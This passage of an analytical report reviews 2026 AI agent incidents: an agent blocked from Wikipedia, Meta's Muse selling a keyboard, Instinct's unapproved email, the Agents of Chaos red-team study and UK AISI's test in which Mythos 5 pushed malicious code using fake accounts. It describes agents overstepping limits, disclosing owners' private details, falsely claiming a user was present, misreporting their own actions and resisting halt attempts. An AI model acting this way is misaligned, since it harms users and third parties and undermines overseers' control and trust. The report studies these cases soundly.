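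Press accounts disagree about how long the agent was editing. Barrientos's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* says it wrote articles for weeks, and Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the agent also claimed to have been editing "for weeks". But The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both say the account started in the first week of March, and editors had flagged it by 6 March, which leaves less than a week. None of these accounts gives the number of edits. The agent said it was editing "at scale", while The Wikipedian says it kept to the pace and volume of a human editor.

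Volunteers called patrollers review every new Wikipedia article, and on 6 March they flagged the agent's writing as AI-generated. The editor SecretSpectre put a standard warning on the account's talk page, the public page where editors leave each other messages. The agent wrote in *Being Flagged* (tom-assistant, 2026), a blog post dated 7 March, that this warning had arrived "today". There may have been two notices, since an earlier post on the blog is about a tag from Wikipedia's reviewers of new pages. Time zones could also explain the different dates.

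The warning said that the text looked like a chatbot's and might contain invented citations. The agent replied in its post that it confirms citations in databases of academic papers. This shows that a paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it, which the agent says it also checks. It admits to other mistakes, such as wrong years and poor judgments about which subjects deserve an article. The Wikipedian called the Long Bets article a competent summary that would pass a casual review but not an expert one. Editors have since redirected the article to another page.

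After the warning, the agent said on its user page that an AI agent operated the account. It admitted in the post that it should have done this from the start, because reviewers could then have decided how closely to check its work.

### The block and the rule on bots

SecretSpectre alerted other editors, and Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account indefinitely for running an unapproved bot. This was the first time Wikipedia's editors had blocked the account of a self-proclaimed AI agent, according to *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), a news column in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper.

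Wikipedia has long allowed bots, which mostly make large numbers of repetitive maintenance edits. Operators must disclose their bots and community editors must approve them, as Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, explains. The agent had not applied for approval. It later said this was because the process was slow, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). It also argued that the rule shouldn't apply to it, because an AI agent is more than a bot. The two defences are hard to reconcile, because an agent exempt from the rule would have had no reason to care how slow approval was. The agent used neither defence in its blog post of 12 March, *The Interrogation* (tom-assistant), and called the block "Fair."

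The argument that an agent is more than a bot rests on a real difference. A maintenance bot's operator can describe its job in advance, whereas this agent chose its subjects as it went along. But editors would more likely have refused the agent approval because of this difference than exempted it from needing approval.

Editors had been debating the same problem since mid-February on the Village Pump, one of Wikipedia's main forums. Some thought the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents, whatever technology they used. Others pointed out that the rule was designed for programs that edit very fast, but an agent can do damage at human speed.

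Approval as a bot might not have made the three articles acceptable, because Wikipedia's guideline at the time already prohibited people from using a language model to generate new articles from scratch.

### The conduct complaint

Editors also tried twice to stop the agent by posting a string of text on its talk page, which seemed to work the first time but not the second.

A blocked user can usually still post on their own talk page. Less than a week after the block, Lebleu returned to the agent's talk page to ask what its purpose had been, in case it was still running. The agent answered at length a day later and gave its owner's full name.

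The Wikipedian reports that nobody had asked for the name, but the agent's blog describes editors asking who ran the account and whether a human was behind it. Both accounts could be true if the editors asked those questions after the agent had named Jacobs. In the blog's version, Lebleu asked whether "Bryan" had told it to edit Wikipedia, so the editors knew at least his first name by then. The disclosure was awkward for them. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing another editor's identity, but the agent had apparently revealed its own owner's, and the editors could not tell whether the name was correct.

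The agent then started a new section on its talk page, partly titled "Conduct concerns", with three accusations against an editor:

1. The editor had been uncivil by calling it a "clanker", a derogatory word for robots.
2. Posting the text string was harassment, because it interfered with the agent's ability to take part in the discussion.
3. Asking for the operator's identity was an attack on a private individual.

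The third accusation is odd because the agent itself had just published the operator's name. The agent noted that the block prevented it from filing a formal complaint on the administrators' noticeboard, and asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page.

All of this had happened by 12 March, because the blog post of that date already describes the loss of access.

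### The blog and its waiting rule

*The Interrogation* is much milder than the matplotlib agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh. The agent objected that editors had questioned it about itself and barely discussed its edits. It accused one editor of trying to manipulate its responses, but conceded that a "hostile" question from the same editor was "not wrong". As The Wikipedian points out, the post omits the conduct complaint, so readers would not learn that the agent had accused anyone of harassment before it lost access.

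The agent also posted on Moltbook to warn other agents about the text string, according to Gizmodo. One agent there offered sympathetic advice.

The agent's blog had a safeguard against reactive posts after rejections and conflicts. According to the blog's GitHub description, *Tom's Blog* (tom-assistant), the agent should write a draft, wait 24 to 48 hours, and publish only after "Bryan reviews". The description cites the matplotlib agent as the example to avoid. A similar review step could have stopped the attack on Shambaugh.

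It is unclear whether the agent followed the procedure. Malwarebytes says the agent waited 48 hours before posting about the block. *Being Flagged* suggests otherwise, because it describes a warning that arrived on the date the post carries. But under the procedure, the agent puts the date in the filename when it writes the draft, so a post that went online two days later could still show the earlier date. GitHub's upload history would be better evidence than the date on the page.

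It is also doubtful that Jacobs reviewed all the blog's posts. The home page, which gives 17 March as its last update, lists 42 posts, 29 of them newer than *Being Flagged*, or almost three a day for ten days. The posts are short, and Jacobs may have read them all, but that would have been a regular chore for someone who had stopped checking the agent's Wikipedia edits closely.

Nothing in the description suggests that software enforced the rule, so the wait apparently depended on the agent choosing to observe it.

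### What Jacobs asked for

According to the agent's account in *The Interrogation*, Jacobs "set a general direction" and the agent chose the articles. By the same account, he did not review the edits before they went online and learned about them "the same way the editors did."

In an interview for 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, Jacobs said there was "a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia" and thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. According to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), he asked it to contribute to articles it found interesting. He worried that it would make mistakes, but after the first few edits he let it work alone and stopped following it in detail. He found some of its articles rather strange.

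The two versions agree on the main point, that Jacobs asked for Wikipedia edits and let the agent choose the subjects, but they differ on how much he saw. Jacobs says he followed the first few edits and then stopped watching, while the agent says he learned about the edits the way the editors did. Jacobs's version is more believable here, partly because it makes him look worse and partly because an agent's account of what its owner knew is weak evidence, for the same reasons as its account of its own motives.

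Jacobs also told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the Wikipedia episode. Gizmodo takes this as evidence that the protest was a performance at his request. That goes a little further than the quotation, since "might have" could mean a firm order or a passing remark he barely remembered. Still, his comment is reason enough not to treat the blog posts as the agent's spontaneous protest.

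The table sorts the agent's acts by what is publicly known about Jacobs's part in them.

| What the agent did | What is known about Jacobs's part | Did he request it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edited Wikipedia | He told the agent to contribute | Yes |
| Wrote the three articles | He left the choice of subjects to the agent | Only in general terms |
| Edited without bot approval | No known instruction | Unclear |
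| Published his full name | No known instruction, and he later objected to editors' attempts to identify the owner | Probably not |
| Made the conduct complaint | No known instruction | Probably not |
| Blogged about the block | He "might have suggested" it, and the blog's procedure required his review | Possibly |
| Warned other agents on Moltbook | A suggestion to write about the episode could have covered this too | Unclear |

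The edits were a nuisance to Wikipedia's volunteers, but they were not an incident in this report's sense, because Jacobs had asked for them. He found some of the results strange, but there is no report that he wanted the agent to stop. Wikipedia requires approval for bots, and the available accounts don't show Jacobs telling the agent to check the site's rules, so the lack of approval looks more like an oversight by Jacobs than disobedience by the agent.

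The agent most clearly acted against its owner's intent when it published his name. It didn't need to reveal who owned it to edit an encyclopedia, and his later objection suggests he would have preferred to stay anonymous at the time. This belongs in the middle grade, for agents that go beyond their task. The harm was probably small, since he was giving interviews under his own name within weeks.

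The complaint also went beyond writing articles, but it is less clear that Jacobs didn't want it. He later criticised the editors over two of its three points, the text string and the questions about his identity. He may have got these criticisms from the agent, or the agent from him, or each may have arrived at them separately because they were on the same side of the dispute.

### The change to the agent's code

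Some evidence suggests that Jacobs was paying attention during the dispute. According to The Wikipedian, the editor whom the agent had accused searched its code history on GitHub and found evidence that Jacobs had changed the code between the two attempts to halt it. This would explain why the second attempt failed. It would also undermine the agent's statement on its blog that text meant to halt it "doesn't affect" its responses, which may have been true only after the change.

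The evidence comes from someone involved in the dispute, though others can check the public code history. The Wikipedian attributes the change to the operator but doesn't explain how the editor ruled out the agent.

If Jacobs did make the change, he was working on the agent after Wikipedia had blocked it and before it made its complaint. He could have told it then to stay off Wikipedia. Instead, it returned to the talk page and was harder to stop than before. The agent may still have thought of the complaint by itself, but Jacobs could have expected it to keep arguing with the editors.

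Some editors wondered whether the agent was real. Bluerasberry and colleagues thought a human probably controlled the account, but said it would now be easy and cheap to set up an agent to run one without further human help. Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in a later Signpost column, *Could Wikipedia be involved in Massachusetts' proposed social media ban for minors?*, quote a Tom's Guide report that a human helped set up the blog but only AI wrote its posts. This fits what Jacobs said, though it doesn't show how much he suggested.

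One editor called the question academic, because Wikipedia would treat a human pretending to be an agent the same way. That is reasonable for Wikipedia, which only has to decide whether to block an account.

### Jacobs's view of the editors

Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction". According to ForkLog, he accepted that editors might want to block the agent but thought they had gone too far by trying to manipulate it and find out who he was. He expects encounters with agents to become normal and thinks moderators will need more constructive ways of dealing with them.

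He was more sympathetic in an interview with Bill Adair for Nieman Lab. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as surprised by "how upset some people got". He said people seemed "disoriented and terrified" and that he was trying to empathise with them. He also thought Wikipedia's community was refusing to face up to new tools, according to a summary of the interview in Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*.

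Jacobs's complaint about the search for his identity has some merit, because Wikipedia lets people edit under pseudonyms and protects them from exposure. According to the agent's blog, an editor asked it to identify his GitHub and LinkedIn accounts and then emailed the account to ask "Is this Bryan?" That was more than the editors needed to decide on a block. Still, they had a good reason to look for a responsible person, because a block stops only one account. Only the owner can stop the agent from making another or make it follow the rules elsewhere. If Jacobs had applied for approval or answered on the talk page himself, the editors would have had someone to talk to.

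The blog kept growing after the account lost its talk page, so Jacobs evidently didn't shut the agent down over the dispute.

### The rule of 20 March

On 20 March, about two weeks after editors flagged the agent, Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The earlier guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) describes the new guideline's two exceptions as small. Editors may use a model to copy-edit their own text, provided a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia into English.

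Beutler Ink puts the vote at 40 to 2. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) similarly reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Volunteers made the decision, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, does not set its editorial policies. Other language editions are having their own discussions.

There is no good evidence that the episode led to the guideline, though it may have influenced some votes. The two were close in time, and Lebleu both blocked the agent and proposed the guideline, but Beutler Ink states that the agent was not the reason for the rule. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes months of heated debate and earlier attempts at restrictions, with editors overwhelmed by reports about AI text. Lebleu told 404 Media that the community had previously been divided,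 but that cautious optimism was giving way to "genuine worry". Agents were part of that worry. Lebleu told Adair that the guideline addressed problems with both humans and agents, and that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

Some coverage gets the order of events wrong. Malwarebytes dates the guideline to March 2025, before the agent's edits, which would mean the agent had broken it. Barrientos writes that editors banned the agent under new rules against bots, but the bot rule was old.

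The guideline was still in force in October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). Like matplotlib's rules, it is easiest to enforce against agents that admit to being AI, and Lebleu said editors had been lucky that this one did. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made AI-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings and disguised its internet connection as a home user's. It fell silent, and editors blocked it. No owner has come forward, so there is no way to tell whether the edits were against anyone's intent.

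## Company-hosted assistants acting in their users' names, August to October 2026

By the autumn of 2026, people no longer had to install a program like OpenClaw to have an agent act in their name. They could download Muse, which Meta launched in September, or use the "always on" helpers that OpenAI calls dots. Both run on cloud computers that the companies provide, according to the Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Downloads of the Muse app have risen sharply since the launch.

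The user sets the task and decides which accounts to connect, but the company writes the software, words the permission prompts and picks the default settings, and can change any of them at short notice. An OpenClaw owner, by contrast, usually controls nearly everything except the model.

Unlike the earlier hobbyists, people using these assistants don't need to set up a server or write a character file for an agent. When owners complained about OpenClaw, its creator could answer that he had made it for "tech savvy people". Meta can't say that about its app, whose plush-toy mascot appears on Instagram. The two best-documented complaints came from people who know technology well, a gadget reviewer and an investor, but neither had done any of that setup.

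Companies run these agents, so the cases below are only comparisons. The same three grades still help show how far each agent went beyond what its user had asked.

### Instinct's unapproved email

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, was testing an assistant called Instinct in August when it "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first", according to her public post, quoted in The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026). Instinct is an invite-only product from the startup Spear Street Technology. Users give it access to their email, calendar, location and screen, among other things, and send it requests by text message or WhatsApp.

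Stanton disconnected her email from Instinct. She argued that each successful action earns a little trust and that "one unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero." She did not claim that the message had done any damage.

Her statement is fairly good evidence that the email surprised her. She called the assistant "a little naughty", which suggests she had no grudge against it. The email's grade depends on whether she had told Instinct to check before sending anything or had only assumed that it would.

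The company later told the Wall Street Journal, in response to the complaints as a whole, that it was taking testers' concerns seriously. Its statement didn't explain why this email went out.

Another tester, Claire Vo, cut off Instinct's access to her Google account and still got a summary of her inbox hours later. The assistant told her that it had stored her emails in plain text to search later. The AI Downside points out that the summary could have come from those stored copies, so it doesn't prove that Instinct kept fetching new mail. Peter Yang, also a tester, reported that Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records until the team added a deletion tool, which it did after people complained publicly.

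After Stanton disconnected her email account, Instinct could no longer use it, but anything it had already copied could have stayed on the company's computers, where she could not delete it herself. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home can at least delete the copies on their own machine.

### The alleged email to the FBI

In September a ChatGPT user claimed that the assistant had emailed the FBI from the user's Gmail account without permission. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) covered the claim and the angry reaction on 20 September. The outrage isn't evidence for the allegation, because the people who were outraged had no more information than anyone else.

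Such a claim could have several explanations. ChatGPT might have reported something without being asked. It might have drafted an email at the user's request, then sent it when the user only wanted to read it. The user might have approved the email without reading the approval prompt properly, or asked for it as a joke. Someone else might have had access to the account, or the user might have made the story up.

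Four records would help to separate these possibilities:

- **The email in Gmail's Sent folder.** This would show that a message left the account, when it left and what was in it. It would not show whose idea it was.
- **The FBI's copy.** This would show the same things, and the user could not have edited it.
- **The full ChatGPT conversation.** The user's prompt is the only thing that can settle whether the user asked for the email.
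- **OpenAI's logs.** These could show whether ChatGPT used its connection to Gmail, and whether the user clicked a button to approve the email.

This claim should in one respect be easier to check than the story told by the matplotlib agent's owner, because OpenAI, which the user doesn't control, should have its own record of the conversation. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, and it could hardly publish a private chat without the user's consent. But if both released matching records, that would largely settle the matter.

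The details matter more here than for Stanton's email. An innocuous email to an acquaintance needs at most an awkward explanation, but an email to the FBI could start an inquiry into the user or someone the user knows. A follow-up saying that a chatbot had sent the email by mistake might not end the inquiry.

### How Muse sold a keyboard

Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in late September. He described himself to the Associated Press as "a guinea pig". Markus Brinsa writes on the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly that one of the items was a small Logitech keyboard, which Robb had listed for 15 Canadian dollars.

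The sale went like this:

1. A buyer named Usman offered 10 dollars, and Muse accepted.
2. Muse sent Usman the street address of Robb's building.
3. Usman arrived at about 9:15 p.m. with his wife and daughter. He messaged that he was there and sent a photograph of the door.
4. At 9:27 Robb's account replied, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was not at home and did not know that anyone was coming.
5. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.
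6. Muse apologised to Usman from Robb's account and offered to try again another day.

Robb found out late that night, when Muse told him. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, takes the times from a screenshot of Muse's message to Robb, in which Muse wrote that the false reply "is on me". Before telling him, Muse had already sent the apology and the offer of a second visit, also without his approval.

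The times come from an agent's own report, which is normally weak evidence. But a list of messages is much easier to get right than an explanation of motives, and Usman and Robb could both check the list against the Marketplace chat. The account also includes specific details that made Muse look bad. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, is nearly identical to the Associated Press article, so it adds no independent confirmation.

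Muse described the 9:27 message as an "auto-reply". If the software sends that fixed text whenever a buyer arrives, no model deceived Usman, and Meta only has to fix the template. If a model wrote the message, the model made up a person's location. Robb had asked for replies that were "short, casual, and human", and "Yep I'm here!" fits that request, which makes it a little more likely that a model wrote it. It is also unclear whether a model wrote the 500 messages that Chris Boyd's agent sent.

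### What Robb had allowed

Robb himself gave Muse his address as the pickup location, along with pickup times and payment options. Grantham-Philips's updated version of the Associated Press article describes the address as part of a template for answering buyers. Muse's permission prompt for running the listing had two options, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", and Robb chose the second.

He took "Allow Always" to mean that Muse could answer messages without asking him each time, but he still expected it to check with him before it accepted an offer or gave anyone his address. That is a natural reading, since most people would distinguish between telling a buyer that a keyboard is still available and inviting the buyer to their home. However, none of the published accounts quotes an instruction from before the sale that told Muse to check first.

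| What Muse did | What Robb had told it or set | How far it departed from that |
|---|---|---|
| Answered buyers | Chose "Allow Always" | Not at all |
| Gave Usman the address | Entered the address for use with buyers, but expected to be asked | Unclear, because the permission could cover it |
| Accepted 10 dollars | Expected to be asked | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Said that Robb was there | Asked for casual, human replies | Went beyond the task |
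| Apologised and offered another visit | Nothing known | Went beyond the task, or at least stretched it |
| Suggested a price $100 too low for another item | Had set a minimum price | Broke an explicit instruction |
| Gave out the address again | Had told it to stop, by his account | Broke an explicit instruction |

The clearest well-documented failure involved the price of the other item, although the stranger at the door got more press coverage. Robb had set a minimum price, and Muse apparently told a buyer that he would accept $100 less. Meta acknowledged the agent's error when the Associated Press asked about it. Disagreement about the agent's permissions cannot excuse the error, because a minimum price is unambiguous.

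The repeat disclosure would be more serious if it happened as Robb describes. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, Robb explicitly told Muse to stop sharing his address, but it shared the address again when he had friends test it. The claim is Robb's own, and a personal blog is a fairly weak source for it, though his friends' chats would be enough to confirm it. Constantin reports a different instruction, that Muse must never agree to a pickup without checking with Robb, so the exact wording of Robb's instruction is also uncertain.

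If the claim is true, one possible cause is that Robb corrected Muse in conversation but the saved template still contained his address. Muse would then have had two contradictory instructions, and it may have followed the saved one. OpenClaw owners can run into a similar problem, but they can open the files and see which instruction the agent is reading, whereas Robb could only ask Muse. When he did, Muse said it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission to share the address, and added, "I never asked you for consent to do so."

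That answer sounds like a confession, but it calls for the same caution as any agent's explanation of its own behavior. Robb had a better source to compare it with, because Meta had contacted him.

### Meta's response

David Singleton, who works on Muse, wrote on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that when Meta looked into similar reports, it had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Singleton was describing earlier cases, and the investigation of this one was not complete, but his statement implied that Robb had probably authorised the sale. Robb disputed this, saying that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer had arrived.

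Robb later learned details from Meta that make both of them partly right. He told the Associated Press that the "always allow" permission led to the disclosure of his address. Muse had asked for permission once, before there was a buyer or an offer, and did not ask again about the specific buyer, price or evening. Robb now accepts that the permission settings were partly to blame, but says that the prompt was easy to overlook and that others could misunderstand it as he did.

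Meta says that Muse checks with users before sensitive actions. If so, either its software didn't classify giving a stranger someone's home address as sensitive, or "Allow Always" switched the check off. Either would be a design choice by Meta that users could not see from the prompt. Meta also warns on its help pages that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", but this doesn't help users decide which button to press.

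Neither button suited Robb. "Allow One Time" would presumably have made him approve replies one by one, leaving him to do most of the haggling he wanted to avoid, while "Allow Always" removed every check. An option that let Muse chat freely but required it to ask before agreeing on a price or sending an address would have matched what he wanted, but only Meta can add one.

Robb made up with the buyer and disconnected Muse from most of his apps. He lives in a building with security, but he thought the same mistake could have been far worse "if some stranger turned up to someone more vulnerable's house." He said he would consider turning Muse back on after Meta improves it, and he has since been testing Grok Bot, a rival from Elon Musk's X.

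### Other complaints about Muse

Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. Magazine, reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including those from Apple's Messages app, without his permission. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the feature is "entirely opt-in". A user would have to turn on both a Mac security setting called Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten says he turned on neither. This is another dispute about what a user agreed to, and the settings on Aten's computer at the time would be better evidence than either man's word. Muse didn't send anything in this case, but it may have read messages from people who hadn't agreed to that.

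In October Meta suspended the feature for sharing Muse chats after sensitive documents turned up in them. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that each shared chat had its own web address, made up of a descriptive title and a random identifier. The identifier was supposed to be hard to guess, but both parts could appear in searchable records of DNS, the system that computers use to look up web addresses. Users had chosen to share the chats, presumably with a few people, and the way Meta built the links made them easier to find, so the agent didn't cause this leak.

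Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported on 18 November that Meta employees had raised concerns in posts after Muse took actions that users hadn't requested. They worried that it could be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. If they are right, this is more worrying than Robb's case, because he could have pressed the other button, whereas being careful wouldn't protect users from the software confusing their accounts.

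Six days later, MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, was leading an investigation by several states into reports that Muse profiled its users and showed some of them other people's bank balances. The investigation doesn't establish that those reports are true.

### Who could stop, explain and change the agents

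An OpenClaw owner can always stop the agent at the computer it runs on, as Summer Yue did. Robb and Stanton couldn't, but they could disconnect their accounts, which for most people is easier than killing processes on a server. Knowing when to do so was harder. Robb learned about the sale after the buyer had come, and Stanton learned about the email after Instinct had sent it. Someone who leaves an agent running at home overnight has the same problem.

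The companies are much better placed to find out what went wrong. Meta has the logs, the source code and engineers who know both, and it told Robb the cause of the address disclosure within weeks. But Robb had to take the explanation largely on trust, and Meta had an interest in blaming the permission he had granted. An OpenClaw owner can look for the cause in the configuration file, as Michael Gu did.

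Companies can also repair a fault for everyone at once. When Meta suspended chat sharing, no user had to install anything, whereas a new OpenClaw release protects only the owners who update. But a company's faults can also affect more people. The wording of "Allow Always" affected everybody who used Muse for a Marketplace sale, while a careless default on one home computer affects one owner and that owner's contacts.

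Other companies and governments can pressure a company in ways that don't work on an anonymous hobbyist. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site. On 2 October Apple announced new controls on what AI agents can access on a Mac, without naming any agent. Knudsen knows whom to question about Muse, but Scott Shambaugh did not know who ran the matplotlib agent.

Usman, the buyer, had no reason to suspect that he was dealing with software, because the messages came from Robb's account and were in the first person. He was disappointed and gave the seller a bad rating on Marketplace, which went to Robb.

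## What happened when similar agents were tested

Meta had the logs, so it could tell Matt Robb why Muse gave out his address. Researchers who test agents also have the logs, and they write the instructions themselves, so they don't have to rely on an owner's memory of them. They can also repeat a situation with one thing changed to see whether the result changes, whereas each incident in the news happened only once.

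Mira, one of Bau Lab's agents, described sending cold emails to the whole lab, and its account made them sound unrequested. But Shapira, Wendler and colleagues write in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that they began their study of the lab's agents by giving them researchers' names and telling them to send greeting emails. Those are probably the emails Mira described, in which case it had been told to send them.

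### Six agents and twenty researchers

The study used six OpenClaw agents. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email account and lasting memory. Each also had a named owner, though Jarvis's was fictional. The agents shared two servers on the chat service Discord with their owners and other people. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. They wrote up eleven case studies, along with some attempts that didn't work.

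The agents showed less initiative than the researchers had expected. People started most of what the agents did, and the agents rarely scheduled runs unless an owner told them to. They kept asking for detailed instructions, even Ash, whose owner had told it to act autonomously. Their low initiative was partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run until an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February. Still, installing OpenClaw does not seem to be enough to make an agent look for things to do. That makes the matplotlib owner's orders to schedule runs and not to ask look more important.

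One ordinary instruction, "check your email and respond when appropriate", did cause trouble. The agent kept replying to emails it had already answered because the researchers hadn't told it when to stop. They eventually limited it to unread emails. Chris Boyd's 500 messages could have started with the same mistake, without a software fault or an attacker.

### A secret that ended up on Moltbook

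One case ended in a public post. A researcher named Natalie gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent owned by Chris, and asked it to keep the password secret. She later pressed Ash to delete the email about the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked Natalie to confirm first. The reset wiped the email software on Ash's machine, and Chris responded, "You broke my toy." The email itself was untouched, and Chris could still see it on the mail provider's website.

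The next day Chris asked Ash to summarise the day before and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook that revealed the secret's existence. In it, Ash wrote "Nuclear options work" and claimed that it would "refuse harmful requests even from authority figures". A day later, acquaintances outside the lab told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password.

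Ash posted at Chris's request, although Chris had left the contents to Ash. The case is therefore more useful as a check on what agents write about themselves than as an example of an unrequested public action. Someone who saw only the Moltbook post would probably conclude that a principled agent had destroyed a secret on its own initiative. According to the logs, an outsider had pushed for the deletion, and the deletion had failed.

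### Obeying people other than the owner

The agents complied with most requests from strangers that didn't look obviously harmful. One researcher talked an agent named Ash into handing over a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, gave an outsider a fictitious Social Security number and bank account number that were in its owner's mail.

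These were takeovers rather than incidents, and the researchers carried them out by talking to the agents, without hiding instructions or breaking into anything. A takeover can therefore look much like an ordinary conversation.

Doug was more suspicious. When a researcher asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner, Andy, it refused and sent an email explaining why, but in doing so it gave out Andy's private email address. The agent that edited Wikipedia similarly published Bryan Jacobs's full name while answering an editor. No one had instructed either agent to disclose these details. Both had apparently treated information about their owners as part of a helpful answer.

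### Loops, real and imagined

During another test, Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in the chat to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash identified the problem but didn't intervene, and Flux realized its mistake after about six minutes. Flux's confusion makes it more plausible that Boyd's flood came from a reply loop like the one OpenClaw's developers later fixed on iMessage, though Flux stopped long before it could have sent 500 messages.

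The researchers had begun studying loops because of a false alarm. A person had been stepping in every few messages to get two agents to write more, and the agents' owner, who thought they were replying to each other without end, panicked and took Flux down. When the researchers later told two agents to respond to each other, the exchange lasted about an hour before the agents ended it themselves.

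The false alarm is a reason for caution about whether the matplotlib agent acted alone. An owner with full access to the agents mistook prompted behaviour for independent behaviour as it happened, and people who could see only the matplotlib agent's public posts had much less evidence to judge from.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026, one of its agents pressured a real maintainer. The agent belonged to the institute, not to an individual, so the case is included only for comparison.

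The task was a "capture the flag" challenge, in which an agent must find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. UK AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that model companies use to block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It had not told the agents to leave the live internet alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

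In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods. When those failed, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project whose developer had no connection with the test, and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried again. Nobody approved the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

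In some runs, AISI's instructions mistakenly barred the agent from the part of the network it needed, so it couldn't solve the task within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in seven of ten such runs. These mistakes don't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in some runs with correct instructions.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had dealt with. AISI published its report on 4 August.

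### The replay

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the agent had good grounds for thinking so, the attack was closer to a misunderstanding than to a disregard for real people. AISI set out to check this, and it introduced the results in October in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The full experiments are the work of Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They proceeded as follows:

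1. They took the summary that context compaction had produced just before the agent submitted the malicious code.
2. They corrected wording that described real people as simulated.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that an attack would affect real people.
4. They let the model carry on from the edited summary. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing reached the internet.
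5. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of 25 runs. Yet after about four clarifications, it was more likely than not to say, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. So an owner who asks an agent whether an action would be wrong may get a good answer but learn little about what the agent will do during a task.

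The researchers then added a section that opened with an order not to attack and told the model to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs, down from 25. Järviniemi and colleagues understandably find those three worrying, since a 12% failure rate is high for such a plain order. But the order did stop most of the attacks, which facts about the maintainer had failed to do. AI Village's agents likewise stopped emailing strangers once Adam Binksmith told them to. This suggests that an instruction such as "never write about a named person" would work better than a reminder that maintainers are volunteers with feelings.

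Compaction can mislead an agent even when it drops nothing. Summer Yue's agent seems to have lost an instruction during compaction, whereas the original summary here preserved a mistake. It used words like "persona" to describe the model's guess about the maintainer, so the model would later read that guess as background.

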